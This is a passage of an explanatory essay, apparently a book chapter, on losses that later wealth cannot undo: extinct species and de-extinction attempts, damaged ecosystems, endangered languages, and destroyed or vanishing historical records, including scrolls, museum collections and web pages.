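### Trying to rebuild a species from its DNA

DNA starts to break up when an animal dies. Allentoft and colleagues (2012) studied bones of the moa, a giant extinct bird of New Zealand, and found that half of the remaining 242-letter DNA fragments broke every 521 years. At that rate, only one in a thousand would be intact after about 5,200 years. Cold slows this greatly, and researchers have read DNA from mammoths that died more than a million years ago. The dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, far too long ago for their DNA to survive.

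An old bone typically yields millions of DNA fragments, most of them under a hundred letters long, mixed with DNA from soil bacteria. Researchers put the fragments in order by matching them to the genome of a living relative, which works badly where the two genomes differ most. Lin and colleagues (2022) used the brown rat's genome as a guide to reconstruct that of the Christmas Island rat, which died out around 1908. They had plenty of well-preserved DNA but still could not recover nearly 5% of the genome. The missing parts included many genes for smell and immunity, which may have been what made the animal different.

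Scientists next edit a living relative's cells so that their DNA is more like that of the lost species. They then move the nucleus of an edited cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, and place the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother.

In April 2025, the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had used this method to bring back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company read DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old, then made 20 edits in 14 genes of grey wolf cells. Domestic dogs gave birth to three pups. Fifteen of the edits copied dire wolf DNA. The other five produced a pale coat using changes already known to be safe, because the dire wolf's own versions of some colour genes might have made grey wolves deaf or blind.

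Colossal estimated that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA. In a genome of about 2.4 billion letters, that leaves some 12 million differences, and the 20 edits covered fewer than one in 500,000 of them. Most of the differences probably have no effect and don't need to be copied, but nobody knows which ones matter.

IUCN's specialists on wild dogs and wolves concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor *proxies*, substitutes that could fill the extinct animal's role in nature. They also worried that such projects could harm the conservation of living wolves. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, had defended the name by arguing that animals that look like dire wolves can be called dire wolves. She later told *New Scientist* that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits, and that nobody could bring back an animal identical to an extinct one.

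The pups might satisfy a visitor who wants to see a big white wolf, but not someone who wanted the dire wolf's lineage to continue.

Better editing would close part of the gap, but an animal also gets things from its parents and surroundings that are not in its genome. Young koalas eat special droppings from their mother, which give them the gut microbes they need to digest eucalyptus leaves. Regent honeyeaters, rare Australian songbirds, learn their songs from older males. Crates and colleagues (2021) found that about 12% of the males now sing only the songs of other species, because too few adults are left to teach them. The first mammoth in four thousand years would have no herd to learn from, and the cold grassland where mammoths grazed has mostly gone.

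### What frozen cells add to a stored genome

A stored genome sequence lists the DNA letters of one individual. Many published sequences have gaps, especially in long stretches of repeated DNA, and most omit the chemical marks that help turn genes on and off. The sequence also leaves out the rest of the cell, and a single individual lacks most of the variation that helps a population resist disease.

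Frozen living cells avoid several of these problems because they contain whole chromosomes in working order. In 1988, researchers froze cells from a black-footed ferret called Willa. By 2020 she had no living descendants, and all living black-footed ferrets came from just seven other animals. That year, a domestic ferret gave birth to a clone of Willa, and in 2024 another of Willa's clones had kits. Willa's genes can therefore return to the population more than thirty years after her death.

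Researchers froze some cells from the last bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees, before she died in 2000. In 2003, they produced one live cloned kid, but its lungs were malformed and it died within minutes. Even a healthy kid would have had no mate, because every stored cell came from the same female.

San Diego Zoo has the best-known collection of frozen animal cells. Mooney and colleagues (2023) found that it held cells from about 5% of the world's threatened amphibian, bird, mammal and reptile species, and that sampling animals already in zoos could raise this to about 17%. Collectors would have to sample the other 83% in the wild. Keeping the samples frozen mostly takes liquid nitrogen and reliable staff.

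Seeds are better still, because each one can grow into a whole plant. The Millennium Seed Bank in England holds seeds of about 40,000 species. But Wyse and colleagues (2018) estimated that 36% of critically endangered plants have seeds that die when dried, so ordinary seed banks cannot keep them.

Sequencing can cover many more species. The Earth BioGenome Project, an international network of laboratories, aims to sequence the genomes of all the roughly 1.67 million named species of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells. In 2025, its leaders estimated that this would cost about $4.4 billion, less than the cost of building three mines like Rhyolite Ridge. The next stage, covering 150,000 species, would cost about $1.1 billion. By 2025, the project had sequenced only a few thousand species. Finding and identifying the organisms is often harder than reading their DNA.

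A civilisation that expected to become very rich could treat these sums as trivial, but it would have to spend the money early. Collecting several unrelated individuals of each species and freezing some of their cells would cost much more than sequencing a single individual, but would give later generations much better options.

### How far damaged ecosystems recover

Moreno-Mateos and colleagues (2017) tested whether ecosystems recover by themselves from damage such as logging, farming, mining and oil spills. They used data from more than 3,000 recovering plots around the world, on land and in water. They compared each plot with an undisturbed one and calculated the average shortfall per year of recovery.

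| What they measured | Average yearly shortfall |
|---|---|
| Number of organisms | 46–51% |
| Diversity of species | 27–33% |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% |

This shortfall is called a *recovery debt*. If a meadow normally supports a hundred beetles but has only fifty for ten years, it has lost five hundred beetle-years, even if the population returns to a hundred in the eleventh. Later recovery does not make up for this loss, because the missing beetles never lived. The averages depend on how long researchers kept watching, so they do not mean that every ecosystem stays a third below normal forever.

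Jones and colleagues (2018) reviewed 400 studies and found that ecosystems rarely recovered completely, and that active restoration, such as planting, worked no better overall than just ending the disturbance. Atkinson and colleagues (2022) concluded that restoration raised biodiversity by an average of 20% compared with leaving land degraded, but still left it 13% below that of undamaged land.

Tropical forests can recover well after farming stops. Poorter and colleagues (2021) studied 77 sites in the Americas and West Africa where people had abandoned their fields. The soil mostly recovered within ten years and the number of tree species within sixty, but the total mass of the trees and the mix of species took more than 120 years. Most of these fields lay near old forest, from which birds and bats could carry seeds. If machines cleared the whole region, there would be no nearby forest to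 supply seeds.

The deep sea recovers much more slowly. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered in *nodules*, potato-sized lumps of metal containing nickel, cobalt and manganese, which grow a few millimetres in a million years. In 1979, a mining consortium tested a machine that collected them. Daniel Jones and colleagues (2025), from Britain's National Oceanography Centre, returned to the site 44 years later and could still see the tracks. Some small or mobile animals had returned to the sediment, and the cloud of mud the machine stirred up seemed to have done little lasting harm. Larger animals that live attached to the seabed were still very rare in the tracks, and many of them need nodules to hold on to.

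That test was small and surrounded by undisturbed seabed. Two months after a larger trial in 2022, researchers found 37% fewer animals and 32% fewer species in the tracks. Commercial mining would clear thousands of square kilometres, so recolonising animals would have to travel much farther.

Miners are also interested in the metals at hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the seabed that support different animals. According to ABC Color, IUCN specialists judged 125 of 201 mollusc species that live only around vents to be at risk from deep-sea mining. People discovered many of these species only about a decade ago. An IUCN expert in TaiwanPlus' *IUCN Warns Nearly 50,000 Species Face Extinction* says that each vent is smaller than a football field, so a single mine could remove a whole community.

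### Why an ecosystem is harder to store than a species

Restoring a forest from frozen cells of every species would still require knowing how the species lived together. A thousand species form about half a million pairs, and any pair might matter because one species eats, pollinates, infects or shelters the other. Biologists have recorded only a small part of these interactions, and they cannot learn the rest from frozen cells.

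Soil is also hard to restore. A centimetre of it can take centuries to form, and a handful contains thousands of kinds of microbes, most of which nobody has grown in a laboratory. Wubs and colleagues (2016) spread a thin layer of soil from a heath or a grassland over old Dutch farmland, and the vegetation that grew came to resemble that of the place the soil was from. The result is encouraging for restoration, but the method requires a healthy heath or grassland to take soil from.

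The result of restoring an ecosystem can also depend on which species arrives first. Fukami and colleagues (2010) put the same wood-rotting fungi on pieces of wood and varied only which species arrived first. This produced threefold differences in how many species survived and similar differences in how fast the wood decayed. Someone could therefore introduce every species on a full list of a forest's species and still end up with a different forest.

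Biosphere 2, a sealed glasshouse of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona, was the most ambitious attempt to assemble ecosystems from parts. It contained a small rainforest, a savannah and an ocean. Eight people moved in for two years in 1991. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the builders eventually had to pump more in. Nineteen of the 25 vertebrate species died out, as did all the pollinators. The builders knew far less than a superintelligence would, and a sealed building is harder to run than an open field. But they had living specimens of everything they wanted, and anyone rebuilding an ecosystem after its species had gone extinct would not.

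The simplest way to preserve an ecosystem is to leave some of it in place. This need not take much land if people choose it well. Joppa and colleagues (2013) calculated that 17% of the world's land could contain two thirds of all plant species. By the formula for how much sparing land delays growth, a party that left 17% of its land alone would fall behind by about a quarter of a doubling time. Many of the remaining species would need other land, and a warming climate might make some of the chosen land unsuitable.

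### What better biotechnology could and could not reach

An optimist can say that these failures reflect the limits of early twenty-first-century biology. Twenty edits to a genome were a lot in 2025, but AI systems that understood genomes well could make 12 million, or write the whole genome from scratch. Artificial wombs could replace surrogate mothers. Simulations could test a million orders in which species could arrive before anyone planted a tree, and robots could teach young birds to sing from recordings. None of this seems to violate a law of nature.

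People have also stored more than they realise. The world's largest natural history museums hold over a billion specimens, and many contain readable DNA. Fontaine and colleagues (2012) found that 21 years typically pass between the collection of a new species and its description, so museums must already hold thousands of unnamed species. Lake mud and frozen ground also preserve scraps of DNA from animals that nobody caught.

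This is a good argument where such material survives. For species with many well-preserved samples, a much richer civilisation may well be able to make healthy animals that closely match the originals. People who care about an unbroken line of descent would still object, for the reasons Elliot gave about restored nature, but others would get most of what they wanted.

If no trace of a species survives, nobody would know what to recreate. An AI could design a plausible beetle for a vanished valley, but nobody could check whether it resembled anything that had lived there. The same problem applies to unobserved animal behaviour, unsampled microbes and unnoticed links between species. Since most species have not been named, a large share of future losses could be of this kind.

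A growing economy could reduce these losses by sending machines to collect specimens from every place before clearing it. Robots might survey a forest far more thoroughly than biologists do now. But some insects emerge as adults only once every 13 or 17 years, and some trees flower together only once every several years. If industry doubled every year, a survey long enough to observe them would delay growth much longer than leaving half of the land alone.

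## Languages and living cultures

A young regent honeyeater that never hears an adult male of its own species grows up singing the wrong song. Children also have to learn their language from other people, and a language has nothing like a frozen cell from which someone could later regrow it.

In March 2026, the catalogue Glottolog listed 7,674 spoken languages that communities have traditionally used as a first language, according to Fluent in 3 Months' *How Many Languages Are There in the World?*. UNESCO's count is higher, at 8,324, because it includes sign languages and some languages that nobody uses any more. Counts also differ because there is no sharp line between a language and a dialect. Reuters' *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* (2026) gives a figure of about 7,500 languages, roughly half of them endangered.

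Researchers in a study described by Reuters estimate that people spoke between 30,000 and 75,000 languages at some point between 1000 BC and AD 1000, before empires and colonial rule replaced most of them. Nobody recorded the number, so the researchers simulated it, starting from the size of language groups among modern hunter-gatherers. If they are right, at least three quarters of that diversity is already gone.

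Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, looked for what puts a language at risk. They compared 6,511 languages on 51 measures, such as climate, land use and laws on education, and accounted for the fact that related or neighbouring languages tend to be similarly endangered. They found that 37% were threatened or worse, meaning they were at least losing first-language speakers, and that about 300 had no first-language speakers left.

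Bromham and colleagues' best model explained 34% of the differences in endangerment. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered on average, so contact with other languages did not seem to do harm. But languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent more years at school. The researchers suspect that roads bring remote villages under the influence of towns, commerce and central government. An AI-driven boom would presumably involve building a lot of roads. However, these correlations don't prove that roads or schools cause the losses, and the schooling figures are only national averages.

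### A loss settled decades in advance

Hale, Krauss and colleagues (1992), in *Endangered Languages*, call a language *moribund* once children no longer learn it as their mother tongue. The loss may not be obvious at that stage. In 1982, teachers in a Hualapai community in Arizona visited the homes of 157 pupils and found that 92% came from families who mainly spoke Hualapai, but the children themselves mostly spoke English, even at home. According to an article from American University, when children understand a language but refuse to speak it, the next generation has little chance of becoming fluent.

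A language whose youngest fluent speaker is 30 may still have speakers sixty years later, even if no more children learn it. Bromham and colleagues call such delayed losses an extinction debt, a term biologists use for species. They estimated its size from the number of speakers of each declining language, the generations that still spoke it and the age structure of the population. They estimate that unless children start learning these languages again, losses will at least triple within 40 years, and at least 1,500 languages will have no first-language speakers by the end of the century.

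In 1992, Michael Krauss, a linguist in Alaska, thought it plausible that 90% of languages would die or become moribund in the following century. The newer forecast is lower, partly because it assumes that every language children now learn reliably will stay safe.

Many of these losses began long before powerful AI. Krauss calculated that children had already stopped learning 149 of the 187 Native languages still spoken in the United States and Canada. Accumulating resources did not cause those losses, but delay could make them final. If people took fifty years to decide what they valued, most of today's middle-aged speakers would be dead by then.

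### What disappears with the words

Speakers of a small language often have names for local reefs, plants and winds that nobody else has named. They may also have songs and poems that do not work in translation because they depend on the sounds of the language.

Some grammatical distinctions are rare too. English separates one from more than one, but Hopi speakers in Arizona can also refer to exactly two people by combining the plural pronoun with the verb form for one person. In *Resisting Language Loss*, Hale takes this as evidence that people's sense of grammatical number rests on two separate yes-or-no choices, which linguists could never have discovered from English alone.

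Ken Hale's main example is Damin, a second vocabulary of the Lardil people of Mornington Island, off northern Australia. Men learned it at an advanced stage of initiation and had to use it with everyone who had taken part in the initiation until they had settled a ritual debt to them. Damin kept the grammar of ordinary Lardil but replaced every word. It had fewer than 200 words, so a novice could in principle learn it in a day, yet Hale reports that its users could express virtually any idea.

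They could do this because each Damin word covered many related meanings. Lardil has 19 pronouns, while Damin had two, one for any group that included the speaker and one for any group that did not. One verb covered eating, giving, speaking and going, and another, with a shorter vowel, covered biting, cutting, hitting and other harmful acts. Whoever devised Damin had analysed the meanings of an entire vocabulary.

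Lardil men in Australia learned Damin, a ceremonial language, as part of their initiation. Missionaries banned initiation early in the twentieth century, and by 1992 the last fluent user of Damin had died. Most of the people who destroyed the language did not know it existed. An AI told to spare everything on a list could also destroy a tradition unknowingly, because the people who wrote the list may never have heard of it.

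### What records can and cannot save

Krauss wanted linguists to give every endangered language a grammar, a dictionary, a collection of texts, and audio and video recordings. With these, descendants can read their ancestors' stories and teach some of the language in schools or use it in ceremonies. But by Bromham and colleagues' count, a third of the languages likely to stop being spoken this century have little or no documentation.

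Even a good record of a language contains only what somebody thought to ask about. Linguists have often recorded old people telling stories, but much less often children quarrelling or couples flirting. A dictionary also can't replace a speaker's judgment about whether a new joke is funny.

Many recordings are also of little use so far because nobody has written down what the speakers are saying. Seifart (2018) calls this the "transcription bottleneck". An hour of speech can take a linguist dozens of hours to transcribe and translate, usually with a speaker's help. Once the last speaker dies, nobody may ever be able to understand some of those recordings.

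Writing a language down does not keep it alive. Latin and Hittite were both written extensively and still died out as spoken languages. Mufwene, in *Language Endangerment*, argues that giving an endangered language a writing system may only preserve it "like preserves in a jar". Hale was more in favour of documentation, but he pointed out that we cannot learn from a record of Damin how the Lardil would have gone on to develop it.

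### Bringing languages back

Hebrew had by far the best start of any revived language. Jews had stopped speaking it as an everyday mother tongue by about the fourth century, but they kept praying, corresponding and writing law and poetry in it, so its revivers had a full grammar and an enormous literature to draw on. They still had to invent thousands of words for modern things and a casual way of talking to babies and shopkeepers. In the 1880s, Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his wife Devora raised a son in Jerusalem to speak only Hebrew. Schools later taught in it, and about nine million people speak it today. But many early speakers had grown up with Yiddish, and their accents and turns of phrase changed the language so much that some linguists consider it partly new.

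The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had had no fluent speakers of their language for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began to revive it in 1993. She later studied it at MIT with Hale. She had a complete Bible in the language, printed in 1663, and deeds, wills and letters that Wampanoag people had written themselves. Related languages that still had speakers helped her work out sounds and words that the documents left unclear. Much of the revived language's grammar and vocabulary is therefore old, but people had to create modern terms and a good deal of everyday conversation, because documents such as land deeds offer little help in talking to a young child. Baird's daughter, born in 2004, grew up speaking the language. The Myaamia, whose homeland was around Indiana, have revived their language in a similar way, using missionaries' dictionaries and linguists' notes.

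Tasmania's Aboriginal people had far fewer records to work from. Colonists killed or displaced most of their ancestors in the nineteenth century, and their languages, perhaps a dozen, survive mostly as word lists, none long enough to revive any single language. Since the 1990s, the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre has combined words from several of them into a language called palawa kani. The community had to settle the spelling and much of the grammar, and no ancestor spoke this mixture. Children now learn it, and official maps use its name for the mountain above Hobart, kunanyi.

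A more capable AI could make better guesses about a lost language's missing words by comparing related languages. But nobody could check those guesses against the original language.

### Why money is not enough

A very rich civilisation could pay a thousand people to learn Damin from Hale's notes and speak it on Mornington Island. They could say everything the old users could say, but they would have no initiation to go through and no ritual debts. Hale thought that even the Lardil would be starting a new tradition if they revived Damin, because nobody remained from the setting in which the old one made sense. He thought this would be exciting but would not undo the loss.

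A living culture consists partly of what its members do: grandparents correct children, children make up slang, and people argue about whether the slang is acceptable. An outsider can pay for a classroom but cannot do these things for the community. Like the carpentry at Ise, these habits have to pass from one generation to the next, and if a generation doesn't learn them, later wealth cannot replace what it would have passed on.

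A single learner cannot re-create a community of speakers either. *A Loss for Words* describes Keyuk, a young Chilean who vowed to master Selk'nam, the language of his ancestors, and pass it on to his children. He also wanted to learn Yagán, and its last native speaker, Cristina Calderón, tutored him by phone, but talking with one person by phone is very different from living in a village where everyone speaks the language.

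Money does far more good while a language still has speakers. In the early 1980s, fewer than fifty children spoke fluent Hawaiian. In 1984, parents and teachers opened a preschool where adults spoke only Hawaiian, and thousands of children have since gone through Hawaiian-language schools. This took salaries, books and a change in the law, which a rich society could easily provide, but it also took families who wanted it and old people who still spoke Hawaiian.

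Another reason cultures are harder than forests to put on a list of exceptions is that a language survives only if its speakers keep choosing it, whereas people can protect a forest by staying out. Confining speakers to preserve their language would be cruel. Living traditions also change, so protecting one means letting the people who practice it alter it, including in ways that disappoint outsiders who loved the old version.

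### What AI has done to small languages so far

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* describes how Kenneth Wehr, a German, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and deleted almost all of its roughly 1,500 articles because hardly any of the writers knew Greenlandic. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. AI developers train their systems on such pages, and a German team found that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages. The systems then produce more bad translations, which people post on Wikipedia. The volunteers' figures are rough, and companies rarely disclose what they train on, so nobody knows how much damage this loop has done.

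Machine translation has helped some Wikipedia editions. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) reports that after Wikipedia added Google's improved translation system to its editing tools in 2019, editors produced 139% more translated content, with no sign of lower quality. But the largest editions gained more than ten times as much as the smallest, and the share of translations from English rose from 68% to 81%. This is compatible with the complaints about African languages, since three editors cannot correct the volume of drafts that a large edition's editors can.

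English dominates the training data as well. Meta said in 2024 that just over 5% of the text it used to train its Llama 3 models was in other languages. Developers have partly worked around this. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that Wikipedia's translation system covers more than 70 languages that other services do not, including 27 that have no Wikipedia yet.

AI may do the most good in transcription. In November 2025, Meta released speech-recognition software that it says can handle more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such software had covered before. Linguists have huge backlogs of recordings to transcribe, and even a rough draft saves time if a speaker can correct it. The software will be much less useful in fifty years, when there may be no speakers left to correct the drafts.

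Whether AI can teach endangered languages is less certain. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock and colleagues (2025) then tested similar methods and found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences, and very little from the explanations of grammar. An AI tutor might therefore be quite good for languages where linguists have collected many translated sentences, but poor for the less documented languages that need it most.

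Good translation could take some pressure off small languages, because their speakers could deal with banks and hospitals without giving up their own language. But a child who talks to an AI in English all day may stop answering her grandmother in the family's language.

### Whether linguists should resist

Hale and colleagues thought linguists had a duty both to record languages and to help communities keep them. Hale believed that a main purpose of human life was to create intellectual wealth, and that people needed many languages and cultures to explore enough ways of doing it.

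Ladefoged (1992), in *Another view of endangered languages*, praised their work but rejected the idea that every responsible linguist must agree with them. Tanzania, for example, was trying to build national unity by spreading Swahili, and saw tribalism as a threat. Ladefoged thought a visiting linguist should hesitate to encourage it. He also described a man in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers, but whose teenage sons spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said so, and was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged asked who he was to say the man was wrong.

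Mufwene thinks linguists should have taken this argument more seriously. They tend to count what speakers lose by changing language and ignore what those speakers gain. In his view, most people who switch languages do so because the new language gets them work, not because they have lost pride in the old one. Dutch and German settlers in America gave up their languages for much the same reason, although both languages had long written traditions.

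This seems right about the parents, and it would be wrong to make children poorer to keep a language interesting for linguists. But the Dahalo speaker's choice shows only that he preferred sons with Swahili and schooling to sons with neither, not that he would have turned down a school that taught in both languages. Research that Bromham and colleagues cite suggests that children in bilingual schools generally do better overall and learn the national language just as well.

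Parents also decide separately whether to pass on a language. Each family might want it to survive but see no point in being the only household that still speaks it, so sensible choices could lead to a result that none of them wanted. Their descendants lose the most and have no say. The linguist Nancy Dorian replied to Ladefoged in 1993 that descendants may come to regret that the language was given up, and Baird's work suggests that some do.

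The best test would be to see what people chose when only the language was at stake. AI might make this possible. If everyone had a good income and a reliable interpreter, no parent would have to give up Dahalo so that a child could get a job. Some would still choose Swahili, but poverty would no longer explain their choice. Only parents who still spoke Dahalo would have this choice, however, because in other families an earlier generation would already have made it under the old pressures.

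## Historical records

Historical records are among the easiest irreplaceable things to protect, because they outlast the people who make them and most are cheap to copy. Nobody can learn a language whose speakers died without leaving a record, but a reader of Greek can still follow an argument by a philosopher who died two thousand years ago, as long as one copy survives. Once the last copy of a text is lost, even a civilisation with nearly unlimited wealth may have no way to recover it.

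### Why nobody can rebuild a lost text

Suppose a fire destroys the only copy of a history a million characters long, about the length of a long novel. In 1951, the American mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess English prose one letter at a time. They were often right, and from their mistakes he estimated that each character carries about one *bit* of information, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

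At one bit per character, each extra character doubles the number of plausible texts, so the lost history is one of roughly 2^1,000,000 possibilities, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. A very rich civilisation could print many of these texts, and they might all read like good history, but it would have no way to tell which one was true.

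Each new bit of information from surviving evidence halves the number of candidate texts for a lost book. But even if quotations, a summary and the author's other books supplied 90% of the missing information, 2^100,000 candidates would remain. An AI that knew the period and the author's habits might need only half a bit per character, but that would still leave 2^500,000 candidates.

Readers often want to know much less than the full contents of a lost text, such as only whether the historian believed that a certain emperor was poisoned. A letter from someone who had read the book could answer that question. If no such letter or other trace survives, more computing power only produces more guesses.

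Under the known laws of physics, a complete description of the present would in principle determine the past, so the smoke, ash, heat and light from a burning scroll may together still contain its text. But some of the light leaves the Earth almost at once. Light from the fire that Julius Caesar's troops started in Alexandria in 48 BC is now more than two thousand light years away, and nothing can catch up with it. The heat that stayed behind spread through the air, where each molecule collides with others billions of times a second. Nobody has a method for gathering all this again, or a serious proposal for one.

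### Scrolls that people could not read

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it carbonised the library of a villa at Herculaneum, near Naples. Hundreds of the scrolls were found in the eighteenth century, looking like lumps of charcoal. *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered* (Kolirin, 2026) reports that scholars tried to open them with weights, chemicals and gases, and often destroyed them. After people opened part of one scroll, PHerc. 1667, in the 1980s, experts gave it a readability score of zero.

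Researchers now read carbonized papyrus scrolls without opening them. They X-ray the scroll, trace the rolled-up sheet through the scan and flatten it on a computer. They then use machine learning to find the ink, which is hard to see because both ink and papyrus are mostly carbon.

Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) describes how a team used this method to read PHerc. 1667 from end to end. The Vesuvius Challenge is a contest that has offered prizes for reading the scrolls since 2023. The team recovered about 1.4 metres of text, consisting of the lower parts of about 22 columns. The text is a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic, from the second century BC.

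A program trained to detect ink could produce letters that were never there, so the team needed an independent check. They scanned another scroll at a resolution high enough to see the ink directly, and the ink matched what contestants had read with machine learning in 2023.

"From end to end" refers only to the surviving part of PHerc. 1667. Attempts to open the scroll by hand destroyed its outer layers and left a core about 8 centimetres high. The roll was once 19 to 24 centimetres high, and scanning cannot recover the missing parts.

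*Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, November 2026) announced the first text from another scroll. Several contestants had found the same eight Greek letters, but the experts could not agree on whether the next letter was mu or nu. Then two contestants produced a slightly clearer image, in which one faint diagonal stroke showed that the marks were two letters, alpha and iota. The phrase probably means "that which is in itself desirable". The experts knew Greek philosophy very well but still needed the stroke to decide between the possible readings.

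The Herculaneum scrolls are good evidence for the accumulate-first plan, but only for records that survive, since waiting cannot bring back a lost one. When nobody can yet read a surviving record, it makes sense to keep it safe until technology improves. PHerc. 1667 would be much more complete if earlier scholars had done so. People who preserve the brains of the dead hope that memories are also records that can be read later.

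### A museum fire and a blasted gorge

On the night of 2 September 2018, fire gutted the National Museum of Brazil in Rio de Janeiro. It destroyed most of the museum's roughly 20 million items, including most of its roughly five million insects, as well as Egyptian mummies and recordings of Indigenous languages that no longer had speakers. Collections in other buildings survived, as did a five-tonne meteorite near the entrance.

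Copies saved a little more. The museum had owned an original map by the ethnologist Curt Nimuendajú showing where Brazil's Indigenous peoples lived and which languages they spoke. A government institute had published it in 1981, so scholars can still use it. Researchers had also made digital scans of a few hundred objects, including the skull of Luzia, a woman who died more than 11,000 years ago. Searchers later found most of the skull's fragments in the rubble. But the scans covered only a tiny fraction of the museum's 20 million items, and an insect that nobody had studied left at most a catalogue entry.

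Three months before the fire, Brazil's development bank had agreed to give the museum 21.7 million reais, then about $5 million, partly for fire protection, but the money had not yet arrived. A far richer Brazil could spend thousands of times that amount and still not get the insects back. The loss also weakens the hope that museum specimens will preserve the DNA of vanished species, since a single fire can destroy a collection kept in one building.

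In May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto blasted two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to reach iron ore, deliberately destroying the archaeological evidence in them. People had used one of the shelters on and off for about 46,000 years. When archaeologists dug part of its floor in 2014, they found about 7,000 objects, including a 4,000-year-old plait of human hair. DNA from the plait linked the people whose hair it was to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, the land's traditional owners today.

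Archaeologists learn much from the layer an object lies in and what lies beside it, and explosives scramble both. Archaeologists have since recovered some objects from under the rubble, but they cannot put the disturbed layers back in order. The traditional owners also lost a sacred place, which even a perfect record of the soil would not have made up for.

Rio Tinto told a parliamentary inquiry that it had considered four plans for the mine, three of which would have spared the shelters. It chose the fourth to reach about eight million more tonnes of ore, worth some A$135 million, or about 1% of the company's profit that year. Like the lithium under Tiehm's buckwheat, the ore was a commodity that was plentiful elsewhere.

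The state government approved the destruction in 2013, a year before the archaeologists made their most important finds, and it had no legal way to reconsider. People who tell their AIs at the start which places to spare could make the same mistake, unless they also tell them to stop and ask when something unexpected turns up.

### How much of the web has gone

For *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) checked whether nearly a million web pages, saved by the web archive Common Crawl between 2013 and 2023, were still online. By October 2023, 25% of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. In most cases, the site still worked but someone had removed the page. The true rate of loss is probably higher, because the researchers counted a page as gone only if it returned a clear error. They counted a page as still online even if its contents had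 been completely replaced.

In a study of nearly five million tweets, 18% were no longer public within about three months. Many disappeared because their writers deleted them or made their accounts private. Historians might regret the loss, but an archive that kept everything would override those writers' wishes.

A web page can survive after a link to it stops working. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) cites a study from 2000 in which 23 to 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers no longer worked. The researchers searched for the missing pages, partly by hand, and found all but 3%.

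The Internet Archive, an American non-profit, saves copies of web pages in a public collection called the Wayback Machine. Its staff checked 5.4 million addresses from the Pew Research Center study by Chapekis and colleagues, including links on news sites, government sites and Wikipedia. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports these results:

| State of the page | Share of addresses |
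|---|---|
| Online, with a copy in the Wayback Machine | 56% |
| Online, with no copy there | 18% |
| Offline, with a copy there | 16% |
| Offline, with no copy there | About 10% |

Older pages were missing more often. About 23% of the general web pages from 2013 were both offline and absent from the Wayback Machine. Even these may survive elsewhere, since Common Crawl once saved them. The pages most likely to be gone for good are those that no archive ever saved, and a sample drawn from an archive cannot include them.

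### News sites that keep archivists out

AI has made saving the web harder. Many publishers have stopped the Internet Archive from saving their articles because they fear that AI companies will take them from its Wayback Machine to train models. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) counts more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limit the archive's access. Most belong to a few large companies. The New York Times also blocks the archive, and SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* quotes a spokesperson who objects that it gives AI companies "unfettered access" to the newspaper's articles.

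It is unclear how often AI companies do this, and no news publisher has confirmed a case to Nieman Lab. But when Reddit began blocking almost all archiving of its site in August 2025, it claimed to have caught AI companies doing this, according to a report that the programmer Willison quotes. The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* cites evidence from *Forbes* that developers have trained language models on the archive.

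The Internet Archive also has to handle large volumes of automated traffic. In *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (September 2026), it apologised to readers because its defences against this traffic were sometimes blocking real people.

Blocking an archive does not delete anything at first, because a newspaper usually has its own copies and may look after them well while it can sell access. But local newspapers often close, and a bankrupt paper may stop paying for its servers. If that happened, AI would have contributed to any loss of records, and a historian in 2080 might find less about a small American town in 2026 than about the same town in 1926, when libraries kept the printed paper.

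Publishers could let archivists save pages without letting everyone read them. The Week reports that *The Guardian* does roughly this. It does not block the Internet Archive's crawlers, the programs that collect pages, but it keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public search pages and bulk downloads. An archive could agree to keep such copies closed for fifty years, by which time few people would pay to read them.

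### Keeping the text and throwing away the book

Some AI companies destroy paper records to copy them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The company planned to keep the resulting files, which included an image of every page and searchable text, forever.

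The judge ruled that this scanning was lawful, but he did not excuse the company's downloading of millions of other books from pirate sites. As quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, he reasoned partly that each digital copy replaced a printed one and that there was no evidence that anyone outside the company saw the copies.

An AI start-up aimed to "destructively scan all the books in the world", according to an internal document quoted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026). For most books, destroying one copy loses almost nothing. If a company cuts up one of fifty thousand copies of a thriller, anyone who wants the paperback can buy another, and the words survive in the scan. The destroyed copy was replaceable by Matthes's test, which is whether a substitute would be valuable in the same way.

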